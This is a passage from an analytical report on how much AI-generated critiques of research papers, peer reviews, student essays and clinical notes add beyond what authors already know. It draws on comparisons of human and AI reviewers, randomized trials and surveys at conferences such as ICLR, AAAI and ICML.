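| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
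| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The all-human panel would lose an average of 3.8 points if one person were removed, 1.3 of which passed all three tests. The all-AI panel would lose an average of 1.0 point if one model were removed, 0.6 of which passed. A second AI critic is therefore likely to add less than a second human.

Reviews from a mixed panel of humans and AIs also take less time to read for each useful point. Points that were both good and unique made up 15% of everything the three humans wrote and 14% of everything the three models wrote, compared with 18% for panels with one AI and 21% for panels with two. An author who already has an AI critique would gain most by asking a person next, while an author who has only human comments has good reason to try a model.

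The models often criticised the same parts of a paper as human reviewers, but for different reasons. At least one of the three models criticised the same part for 83% of the human points, but at least one made the same criticism for only 46%. Even among the human points that passed all three tests, the models together missed about 41%.

Some of those omissions may come from the five-point limit. The researchers built a benchmark from 78 of the papers and used it to test newer models. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five points to fifteen, it matched 42% of the good human points, up from 27%. The model made only about twice as many points, and an AI judge rated them at least as highly as before. Asking one model for a longer critique may therefore be a reasonable alternative to asking a second model.

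### Similar reviews of different papers

AI reviews can also resemble each other across papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The study converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and scored how similar the embeddings were. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

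Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small, but some of the other reviews may also have involved AI, which would make the true gap larger.

The gap was much larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.55 for Claude's reviews and 0.65 for GPT-5.1's. Among reviews of the same paper, the average was 0.81 for humans and 0.88 for AI. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

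This is compatible with the shuffling test, in which GPT-4's comments almost never matched human comments on other papers, because a stock question can be specific to a paper once the model fills in the details. For example, "How does the method handle missing claims?" and "How does the method handle blurred photographs?" use the same template but need different answers.

Embeddings can't reliably distinguish shared phrasing from shared criticism. The gap widened when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in each review, so the standard opening summary doesn't explain it. But their AI reviewers all used the same prompt, and another might have produced more varied reviews. The matched points in the study of Nature papers are better evidence of how much one critique adds to another.

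Even so, the uniformity of AI reviews is a reason for an author to discount some questions. If almost all of a model's reviews include a question about how sensitive the method is to its settings, the student learns very little about her own program from that question. She could check by having the model review a few papers she knows well and seeing whether the same question appears.

### Subjects that each kind of reviewer favours

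In the study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 commented on the implications of ICLR papers about seven times as often as human reviewers did, but on their novelty about a tenth as often. Both asked for more experiments, but GPT-4 was about twice as likely to request tests on more datasets, while human reviewers were nearly seven times as likely to request an ablation, a test that removes one component of a method to see what it contributes.

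Reviews by more recent models still emphasise different things from human reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews by 12 models with human reviews of 898 machine-learning papers. Nearly all the models criticised clarity less than people did. For seven of them, including GPT-5.4, the share of criticisms about clarity was 14 to 20 percentage points lower than in human reviews. Several models criticised reproducibility more, by up to 13 points. Part of that difference may come from the prompt, which named reproducibility as one of six subjects to assess.

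Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closer than GPT-5 mini to the mix of subjects in human reviewers' criticisms. Li and colleagues classified only what each criticism was about, so their results can't show which criticisms were right.

In their comments, the scientists who graded the Nature reviews most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods, reading code and having technical knowledge of a field. Their most common complaint was that a model had treated normal practice in the field as a flaw, as in the CERN example. Another frequent complaint was that a model had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript contained an equation for correcting it.

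Some of these subjects are probably more likely than others to tell an author something new. A researcher who tested her method on three datasets knows she didn't test it on ten, so a request for more probably repeats a doubt she already had. She is a poor judge of whether her explanations are clear, because she already knows what she meant, and human reviewers have more to offer here than AI. She can also easily miss a mismatch between her equations and her code, which a model will check for more thoroughly than most people. These are guesses, and no study has tested them against authors' own lists of doubts.

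### What authors' replies reveal

ICLR publishes authors' replies to reviewers, and some replies give clues about what the authors had already considered. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) collected reviews and replies for about 19,000 papers submitted between 2020 and 2026. GPT-4.1 divided the reviews into points and labelled each reply by whether the authors accepted the point as valid and what they did about it, such as promising a revision, leaving it for future work or pointing to something already in the paper. People checked a sample of the labels and found that about 94% were right.

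A reply that points to existing content is a rough sign that the author had dealt with the matter before the review. Hindsight bias can distort an author's answer when she is asked whether a point was new, but it can't have created a passage that was in the manuscript before anyone criticised it. If she accepts the point but shows where the paper covers it, the point was probably not new to her. If she rejects it because the paper already covers it, it is more likely to be a false alarm, like the one about air quality.

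Authors accepted a human reviewer's point and referred to existing content in 2.1% of cases, and rejected the point with such a reference in 1.3%. The researchers also asked 13 authors to assess comments by three AI models on the authors' own papers. Depending on the model, they accepted the point and referred to existing content in 3.1% to 8.1% of cases, and rejected it with such a reference in 4.6% to 24.2%.

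AI critics may therefore be more likely to raise points that authors have already covered, but the evidence is thin. Each model contributed only 62 to 65 comments, so the lowest rate is just two comments. The two highest rates, 5 and 15 of 62 comments, both come from a small model that the researchers trained themselves, which is much weaker than the leading models. The settings also differed, because authors replying in public want to persuade reviewers and may promise a revision even when the paper already covers the point, whereas the 13 authors filled in a private questionnaire.

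These replies also omit most of what authors know. An author can't point to a doubt she never wrote down. If a reviewer had complained about the untuned baseline, the student would have promised to fix it, and her reply would have looked the same as one about the shared customers. The rate at which replies refer to existing content therefore can't be used to estimate how often a critique repeats doubts the author already had.

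Mun and colleagues also analysed "novel" AI feedback, but they defined it loosely. They collected the points that at least two human reviewers had raised and that the reviewed paper's authors had accepted and agreed to act on. An AI point counted as novel if it matched none of these and another model predicted that authors would accept and act on it. A point that one human reviewer had made could therefore still count as novel.

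They used this definition to compare two ways of training a small model, Qwen3-8B. Training it to imitate successful human comments raised the share of novel points it made by 24%, mostly through requests for tests on more datasets. They then trained it further on pairs of better and worse feedback, which raised the share to 88% above the original model's, with gains across more subjects, including ablations.

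The predictions are a weak substitute for authors' opinions. The researchers trained the predicting model on replies to human comments, then added a separate quality filter to catch mistakes typical of AI. Together, the model and filter predicted success for 38% of the comments by Gemini 3 Flash and 8% of those by the untrained Qwen3-8B. The 13 authors who judged comments on their own papers said they would act on 57% of Gemini's and 32% of Qwen's, by revising the paper or taking up the point in future work. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but their estimates of how many comments are useful differ widely, and neither measured whether the author had already thought of the point.

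## Randomized trials of AI feedback

A randomized trial gives better evidence of whether people act on AI critique than predictions based on how authors replied to other reviewers. Researchers give the critique to some participants and compare their behavior with that of the rest. Because the participants who receive it are chosen at random, a difference between the groups is an effect of the critique or of something that came with it.

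Whether a critique leads to revisions doesn't show whether it told the author anything new. If a critique got the student with the fraud-detection paper to retune the older program, a trial that counted revisions would record an effect, although she already had doubts about the tuning. If a model told her about the shared customers an hour before the deadline and she submitted the paper unchanged, the trial would record no effect, although this was new to her.

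### Unrequested feedback on preprints

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large trial of AI feedback on researchers' own papers. The trial used papers from 150 fields, posted between January and June 2024 on arXiv, a website for papers that journals have usually not yet reviewed. For a random half of the papers, the team emailed the researchers who wrote them a link to a private page of AI feedback, which contained a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. Researchers with papers in the other half received nothing.

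The emails went out in June and August, one to five months after the papers first appeared. By then, 3,320 of the 34,340 papers already had a new version, so the researchers excluded them, leaving 31,020. Over the next month, papers in the feedback group had an average of 0.044 new versions each, compared with 0.039 in the control group. That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The difference was narrowly statistically significant. A rough calculation from the two averages gives a plausible range from almost no effect to about twice the reported one.

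The average includes authors who never opened the email. If only a tenth of authors read the feedback and the email changed nothing for the rest, the effect on those who read it would be ten times as large, or one extra revision for every 20 papers. Counting new arXiv versions also misses authors who corrected a flaw only in the copy they sent to a journal.

Wang and colleagues used software to compare the old and new versions. The two groups differed little in corrections to language and formatting, so the grammar check probably doesn't explain the result. Substantive changes, such as those about ethics or novelty, were somewhat more common in the feedback group, but the researchers describe this only as a tendency in an exploratory analysis.

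### Which authors responded

The researchers also grouped the papers in four different ways and estimated the effect separately in each group. One grouping was by h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each.

| Group with a significant effect | Increase in revisions | P value in the opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in a country with English as an official language | 19.9% | 0.98 |
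| Papers that cite fewer works | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Authors with a lower h-index | 20.2% | 0.31 |
| Authors with shorter careers | 18.9% | 0.28 |

A P value of 0.31 means that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large 31% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI feedback may help most where other criticism is hard to get. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between groups, but their main text reports only a separate test for each group.

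An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are similar. Suppose feedback adds 0.007 revisions per paper for junior authors and 0.003 for senior ones, each with a standard error of 0.0033. The first effect is significant, at about 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the second, at 0.9, is not. The difference between them is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.0047, so it could easily be chance. The strongest case in the table for a difference between groups is language, where feedback added 0.007 revisions in one group and apparently close to none in the other. By a similar rough calculation, even that gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors with a sample of this size.

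If the difference is real, it could have several explanations. Junior authors may have more flaws in their work that they haven't noticed, have more known problems they haven't yet fixed, or be more willing to open an email from strangers.

### New information, a reminder or mere contact

The same uncertainty applies to the main result. The feedback may have told some authors about flaws they hadn't suspected. It may have reminded others of problems they already meant to fix. Or any email about a paper may have been enough to make its author reopen the file.

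A control group that receives nothing can't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an email without real content could in principle have helped, but they argue that authors might have dismissed it as spam, which would have made it a poor comparison. They give two reasons to think that authors engaged with the feedback itself. One is the tendency towards substantive changes. The other is that, among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI use, those in the feedback group later used AI slightly more. A detection program estimated that AI had written or modified 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts, compared with 14.2% for the control group.

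These points count against the idea that merely being contacted prompted the changes, but the AI reviews may still have only reminded authors of problems they already knew about. An author who sees a familiar worry in an AI review may finally run the missing experiment, which is a substantive change. The later use of AI is even weaker evidence that the reviews offered anything new, because an email that demonstrates a free and convenient tool could encourage people to try it even if they learned nothing from its criticisms.

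The spam objection is reasonable for an empty comparison email, but a future trial could send several kinds, including some with content.

| Email | Contact | Reminder of stated doubts | Other criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Invitation to post an improved version | Yes | No | No |
| List of the limitations stated in the paper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full AI critique | Yes | Yes | Yes |

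The difference between the last two rows would show how much the critique achieves beyond repeating doubts the authors had already stated. Some of that difference could still come from repeating doubts they had kept to themselves, so the trial would also need to ask some authors to list their doubts beforehand.

### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI feedback on peer reviews at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly divided the conference's papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted private comments on it. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments.

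The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks in reviews. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, and a fourth checked their accuracy and removed nitpicks. A further test blocked feedback that only restated the review.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. These groups aren't quite comparable, because the system sent no feedback on 2,692 eligible reviews that it rated good enough, and another 829 failed its quality tests. If none of those reviews changed, the update rate for all eligible reviews in the feedback group was still 22%. The effect is far larger than in the preprint trial, but these reviewers had finished writing their reviews an hour earlier and could still edit them.

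Two AI researchers compared original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated one in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. Nobody compared these updated reviews with those that people in the control group had updated on their own, which may also have improved. The judges may also have preferred the updated reviews for their length, since reviews updated after feedback grew by an average of 80 words.

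By design, the system did not suggest new criticisms of the papers. It mainly got reviewers to write down more of what they already knew. One reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. The system prompted the reviewer to explain why that was a problem, and the reviewer drew on their own knowledge to add a paragraph citing two earlier works that went beyond the assumption. This is good evidence that a prompt can change a piece of work considerably without giving its author any information about the subject.

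In another case, the reviewer probably did learn something from the feedback. The reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 and a particular dataset instead. Such corrections were rare, because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, based on a model's comparison of the review versions. Those who updated their reviews adopted about two thirds of the comments they received, which is hard to explain by contact alone. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* also reports that authors' replies were 48 words longer on average when their reviewer had been eligible for feedback. The trial can't show what reviewers thought of the comments, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied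 through surveys and interviews in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*.

### What people fix without being told

A trial in Nairobi offers a way to measure how many problems people would have fixed without AI feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 106 clinicians at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part. GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and decisions for errors as they entered them into a patient's record. It raised a red alert for serious concerns, which the clinician had to acknowledge but could then disregard.

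A random half of the clinicians saw the alerts. For the other half, the model ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded its alerts without displaying them, so the researchers could see what happened to flagged problems when clinicians weren't told about them. In this control group, the model's first rating of at least one part of the visit was red in 45% to 50% of visits, and its last rating was still red in about 40%. By the model's ratings, then, clinicians who saw no alerts resolved few of the problems on their own.

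At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left nearly as many unresolved as those who didn't see them. Faster software had already reduced delays. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so it started coaching clinicians. It also told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved then fell to 20%, while the control group's share stayed at 40%.

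Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the alert group during this second period. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. The alerts were similar in both periods, so much of the later improvement probably came from getting clinicians to act on them.

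The hidden alerts still don't show what the control clinicians knew. A clinician might have known a test was advisable but skipped it because the waiting room was full. An unresolved alert can also be a false alarm. The doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits where the model's last rating of the diagnosis was red, and in 21% of those where it was green.

The same method would work for papers. Researchers could have a model criticise every draft but send the critiques to only half of the authors. If the other authors still fixed a problem that the unsent critique had identified, they probably already knew about it or soon found it themselves.

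### Mistakes that teaching assistants overlooked

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested AI feedback that teaching assistants reviewed before students saw it. In an economics course at the University of Michigan, 354 students wrote two essays, and 11 teaching assistants commented on the first drafts. For one assignment, each assistant used FeedbackWriter, a program running on GPT-4o. It judged whether the essay met each item on the marking scheme and suggested a comment, which the assistant could use, edit or dismiss. For the other assignment, the assistant had the same marking scheme and a stock of old comments but no AI. The researchers randomized the order of the two conditions.

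The average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate the benefit at five percentage points (0.50 standard deviations), or about two more items on the marking scheme. The two groups did about equally well on a later test of the same economics material, so the better revisions didn't lead to measurably more learning.

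GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that generated the suggestions. It agreed with a human expert on 85% of 2,100 judgments, but its mistakes could favour the AI group. Suppose it wrongly marks an essay as failing to explain who pays a tax. The assistant passes this comment to the student, who adds the explanation and gains a point for an improvement the essay didn't need.

In interviews, the assistants said that the AI had caught student mistakes they had overlooked. Some of its points were therefore new even to experienced critics with a detailed list of what to look for. One assistant found the time spent checking the AI's judgments "minimal" compared with the time saved when it caught something. Three who had worked without AI said they noticed mistakes in the final drafts that they had missed the first time.

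The trial can't show how often the AI found mistakes that the assistants had missed. The assistants kept 89% of the AI's judgments and reversed 11%, but the ones they kept include all those they would have made themselves. They said they made up their own minds before consulting the AI. If the program had asked them to enter that first judgment, researchers could have counted the mistakes that only the AI found.

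A student may already have known about a problem that was new to the assistant, such as a thin paragraph. Assistants with AI also wrote more comments on the first drafts, averaging 10.5 for the first assignment and 15.1 for the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without it. Some of the improvement may have come from reminding students of more things at once.

### Control groups that revised alone

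None of these trials asked a control group to reread its own work for the same length of time without a critique. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) came close. In that trial, 459 secondary-school students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, and then revised it either with feedback from GPT-3.5 or with no feedback.

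The feedback improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations more than revising alone, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This difference excludes whatever students found by rereading, so it is closer to the critique's own contribution than the preprint trial's results. It still doesn't show whether the feedback gave students any new points, because the feedback also raised their motivation by 0.36 standard deviations, nearly twice its effect on the essays. They may have worked harder or longer on problems they already knew about.

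*Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 459 students, who also rated their own essays before and after revising. On average, the second ratings of students who received AI feedback were no more accurate than those of students who received none, though they should have been if the feedback had revealed many unsuspected flaws. Among students whose first ratings had been far off, accuracy improved more with feedback than without it. In an exploratory analysis, students whose first ratings had been accurate became less accurate after receiving feedback. An overall rating is a much cruder measure than a list of doubts, but the pattern suggests that AI critique is most informative for people who misjudge their own work.

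Other trials have compared AI critique with generic advice. Lu and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT's feedback improved students' writing more than pre-written comments did. Both groups received something to read, so merely receiving feedback doesn't explain the difference. The result also makes it less likely that a list of common faults would have worked as well.

An AI critique may have a different effect if people evaluate their own work first. Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, randomly assigned 48 sections of university science courses, with 1,176 students, to four kinds of feedback. Students who evaluated their own argument before reading the AI's critique did better on a later task without AI than students who went straight to the critique. No group evaluated its own work without also receiving feedback, so self-evaluation alone may have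 produced the advantage. Ates also notes that the groups may have spent different amounts of time on the task.

No randomized trial of AI feedback appears to have given both groups equal time and studied researchers revising their own papers, or other experts. This gap matters most for experts because they know their work well and probably have more doubts about it than a student has about a school essay. Suppose 4% of authors revise a paper in a given month if left alone, 9% do so if asked to spend half an hour rereading it, and 10% do so after receiving an AI critique. In a trial that left its control group alone, the critique would appear to more than double the revision rate, although rereading would account for five of the six percentage points gained.

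## What authors and reviewers report in surveys and interviews

At AAAI's 2026 conference, each paper's AI review appeared alongside at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues attached a questionnaire to each review and received 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee reviewing. Respondents rated the statement that the review "raised points that I had not previously considered" from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and AI reviews scored 0.61 higher on average than human ones. Among the nine qualities rated for both kinds of review, AI had a larger lead only on identifying technical errors (0.67).

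The statement compares a critique with what the respondent already had in mind, and very few of the experiments and trials made that comparison. But many respondents were judging a critique of somebody else's paper.

### Whose surprise the survey measured

Authors supplied only 575 of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews, but 2,500 of the 3,825 about human reviews. The 0.61 figure therefore mostly compares committee members' opinions of AI reviews with authors' opinions of human ones. Pooling the two groups this way can distort AI's lead. For example, authors might give AI reviews an average of 0.4 and human reviews 0, while committee members, who know the papers less well, might give them 0.9 and 0.6. AI would then lead by 0.4 among authors and 0.3 among committee members, but by 0.55 when their responses were pooled in the survey's proportions. With other averages, pooling could shrink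 the lead. Biswas and colleagues report, however, that AI's advantages were larger among authors than among committee members, so the result doesn't rest only on people reading someone else's work.

AI's lead on technical errors also depends partly on what reviewers had noticed. A committee member copied the questions reviewers were asked about AI reviews into *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, a forum thread that Joanne started. The full statement on technical errors refers to those "that I had not discovered". An error the reviewer missed is more likely than most points to be new to the author as well.

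We can't tell from a lead of 0.61 how many people learned something. The lead would be about the same whether AI and human reviews averaged 0.2 and −0.4 or 1.5 and 0.9. One unfamiliar point is also enough for a respondent to agree that a review raised something new, even if the point is trivial or wrong. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), make technical errors (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, some complained that the AI reviews were too long. A long review is more likely to include points the reader hadn't considered, and some of these are new to the reader because they are false.

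Everyone answered after reading the reviews, so hindsight bias probably made points from both kinds of review seem more familiar than they had been. If it affected both equally, the difference between them would remain. Human reviews also came with ratings, while the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and authors may judge a review more kindly when it can't lower their paper's score. Authors rated AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so disappointment over rejection can't fully explain those ratings.

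### Why the survey's results can all be true

Other answers in the same survey look less favourable to AI.

| Statement about the AI review | Who rated it | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have trouble catching | Committee members | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught | Committee members | 49.4% | 14.0% |
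| It changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee members | 13.8% | 55.6% |

These answers are compatible with the lead of 0.61 because they use different baselines and standards. Suppose the student's AI review points out the shared customers and the missing unit on her chart, and one human reviewer also noticed the customers. She would agree that the AI raised points she hadn't considered, but not that it raised important points the human reviews omitted, because they omitted only the missing unit, which is minor. Another reviewer, who had already decided to reject the paper because of its small sample, might learn about the customers from the AI review and still report that his evaluation hadn't changed.

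An author can also agree that the AI raised an important point the human reviews omitted even if she already suspected it herself, so the 34.4% doesn't estimate how many authors received a valid point that was new to them.

This is roughly what one would expect from the grading of reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, where AI reviews added about one good point to the human reviews for every two papers. If such points were spread randomly, about 39% of AI reviews would contain at least one.

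The 13.8% figure measures changes in decisions, but a review can contain useful information without changing a reader's verdict. Most flaws in a paper are reasons to revise it, not to change the decision to accept or reject it. An author who wants to improve her draft may still find it worthwhile to address a point that changes no reviewer's verdict.

The respondents may not have been typical. The conference generated AI reviews for 22,977 papers and received responses about them from 575 authors, so at most one paper in 40 is represented. Among all respondents, 57.8% said they had expected AI reviews to be useful, and 16.8% said they hadn't. People who were pleasantly surprised or annoyed by the AI review had more reason to respond than people who forgot it.

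### Authors who used Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Two further surveys cover critiques that authors received from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before submitting their papers. The tool's developers also tested it on SPOT. The first survey was for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers by the end of the experiment. Over 100 people answered the survey. Among those who let Google publish their feedback, 97% found the tool helpful and 81% said it had improved their paper's clarity.

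One author's comment is better evidence of novelty than either percentage. The tool had found an error that made a proof entirely incorrect, which the author called an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Authors have little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. But Google chose which comments to publish, so this one can't show how often this happened.

The second survey followed a larger programme in January 2026, before the deadline for the machine-learning conference ICML. Google researchers and the conference's program chairs jointly reported the results in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues). The tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Of the 869 people who responded to the survey, 73.3% rated the feedback as very or mostly helpful.

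Of authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% reported that the tool had identified significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those whose papers had experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. These questions are more informative than a helpfulness rating because they are about what the authors did.

The responses cover at most 19% of the papers. If the tool found no significant theory gaps in the other papers, and those were as likely to contain theory, the share for all theory papers would be about 7%. The true figure is probably higher, since some busy authors with serious gaps to fix would have ignored the survey, but the responses alone can't narrow the range much.

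### What the effort of a repair reveals

The effort an author spends fixing a problem is fairly good evidence that the criticism was valid and mattered. An author who spends an hour closing a gap in a proof presumably agrees that the gap is real and important. A false alarm also takes time, but she would spend it checking the argument and rejecting the objection.

It is weaker evidence that the point was new, because authors usually fix the quick problems they know about first, so the known problems still in a draft just before a deadline tend to be the ones that take longer to fix. Suppose a critique finds 15 real flaws in a draft, five of which the author already knew about.

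| Time to fix | New to the author | Already known | Share that was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Over an hour | 3 | 4 | 43% |

In this case, authors are less likely to have learned something new from the comments that led to longer repairs. An author who had noticed a misplaced minus sign would have corrected it immediately, so a comment pointing one out is probably news to her. The student already knew that her baseline was untuned, but fixing it would take an afternoon and she had put it off for weeks.

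Theory gaps may not follow this pattern, since a significant gap can mean that a theorem is false. Few authors would knowingly submit a proof with such a gap, so many of the gaps behind the 35.4% were probably new to the authors. But some may have known that an argument was incomplete and planned to finish it before the deadline.

The 31% figure for new experiments is weaker evidence of novelty, since authors usually know which experiments they haven't run. They may have used the critique to decide whether an experiment was worth running, which would still be useful. One ICML author praised the tool for raising issues that reviewers might question. Authors can value that help even if they had already thought of every issue.

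If each author had spent even a minute at upload listing the problems they already knew about, the thousands of lists would have shown roughly how many of the theory gaps were new to them.

### An early survey with a revealing comment

In their 2023 study, Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers who chose to upload their own papers for GPT-4 to review. Of these, 65.3% thought the AI feedback offered, at least to some extent, perspectives that humans had overlooked or underemphasised. The survey is an example of how the meaning of novelty can change between a question and its interpretation.

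That figure concerns points that other people had missed, which may not have been new to the author. In support of it, Liang and colleagues quote one author who said the model had raised limitations that human reviewers hadn't, but who added that "as authors we were aware of it and were expecting it".

Another question asked researchers how well the feedback matched what they thought or would expect to be the significant issues with their paper. More than 70% saw at least partial alignment, and 35% saw considerable or substantial alignment. If those answers accurately reflect doubts the researchers had before reading the feedback, much of the feedback repeated or confirmed what they already suspected.

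Hindsight bias makes that reading uncertain. The question also combined what authors thought with what they would expect, and an author can expect reviewers to criticize something she doesn't consider a flaw. The true overlap with prior doubts could therefore be much lower than the answers suggest.

### Reviewers who called the feedback generic

In a trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviewers' own reviews rather than on papers. The trial measured how often reviewers changed their reviews but not what they thought of the comments. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine.

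On a seven-point scale, reviewers rated the relevance of the feedback at 4.5, slightly above neutral, and its constructiveness at 3.9. In interviews they often complained that the feedback was vague. One called it "very generic, nothing valuable", another compared it to a checklist, and a third said the system had advised him to add more references, which changed little. Some found the suggestions redundant because they thought their reviews already gave authors enough to act on.

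One reviewer had told the authors to add an experiment and explained why. The system then suggested that he also ask why the authors hadn't run it. He found this strange, and it is hard to see what he could have learned from it about the paper or his review.

Reviewers may also call feedback "generic" because they are reluctant to reopen finished work. The same reviewer disliked the system because it was "like a critic" and said he wouldn't revise a review once he had finished writing it. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, with a modest correlation of −0.30. They may have had less to learn from the feedback, or been more confident in their reviews, whether or not the reviews needed changing.

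Several reviewers said the feedback had improved their reviews but still didn't consider it useful. It had made their remarks longer, clearer or more polite, while they wanted help with harder tasks, such as judging whether a paper's idea was original. So a critique can improve a piece of work and still disappoint its author if it leads her to write down what she already knew. In the experiment with the agreeable chatbot, by contrast, students rated it about as helpful as a chatbot that improved their programs far more.

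Unusually, this survey can be checked for self-selection, because the trial recorded what reviewers did. Reviewers changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback in the trial, but 56.9% of survey respondents said they had edited theirs. Chen and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and flyers, and suggest that these volunteers were more engaged than most reviewers. Some may also have misremembered, since the survey stayed open until five months after the reviewing ended.

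If ICML's respondents were just as unusual, about 17% of theory authors would have significant gaps to fix, instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the two surveys covered different tools and recruited people differently, but it suggests how much survey results from volunteers can differ from the behaviour of everyone who received a critique.

### Students whose hesitations the model could see

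Zafar, Minhas and colleagues (2025), in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, tested AI feedback that took into account how students wrote their essays. Twenty undergraduates each wrote an essay in 20 minutes. Google's Gemini received the finished text, copies of the draft saved every three minutes, and a log of what the student had typed and deleted. It then commented on the essay and on how the student had revised it.

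Fifteen of the 18 students who answered a survey with open questions said the feedback had identified central problems, such as an unclear thesis or weak organisation. Zafar and colleagues describe these as struggles "that writers often sense but can't always name". That would place them with the student's unease about her results table, between a prior doubt and a new point. However, this is the researchers' own description. One student said the summary of revisions "reflected where I struggled the most with grammar and flow", which doesn't show whether the student could have named those problems without the feedback.

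The logs contained unusually direct clues to what had troubled each student. In one case, the model noted a long pause and heavy rewriting near the conclusion, and inferred that the student had found it difficult to write a strong ending. The student already knew that, and would have learned something new only if the comment had explained what was wrong with the ending.

Ten of the 18 students objected to how the feedback treated their revisions, and several pointed out that it mentioned mistakes they had already corrected. These are unusually clear cases of feedback that wasn't new, because the students had made the corrections before they received it. The students still rated the feedback 4.6 out of 5 on average for helping to improve their writing, so their ratings are a poor measure of how much of it was new to them.

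The study was small, and Zafar and colleagues don't describe a group that received feedback on the finished essay alone, so it can't show whether the logs made the comments more perceptive. But researchers could use a typing log in another way if they kept it from the critic. An author who rewrote a sentence six times was probably worried about it, and the log records the rewriting before any critique can influence her memory. Researchers could compare the critic's points with the passages the author reworked most and those she wrote once and left alone. A valid point about a passage she left alone may well be something she hadn't suspected, although she might have known the passage was weak but not how to fix it.
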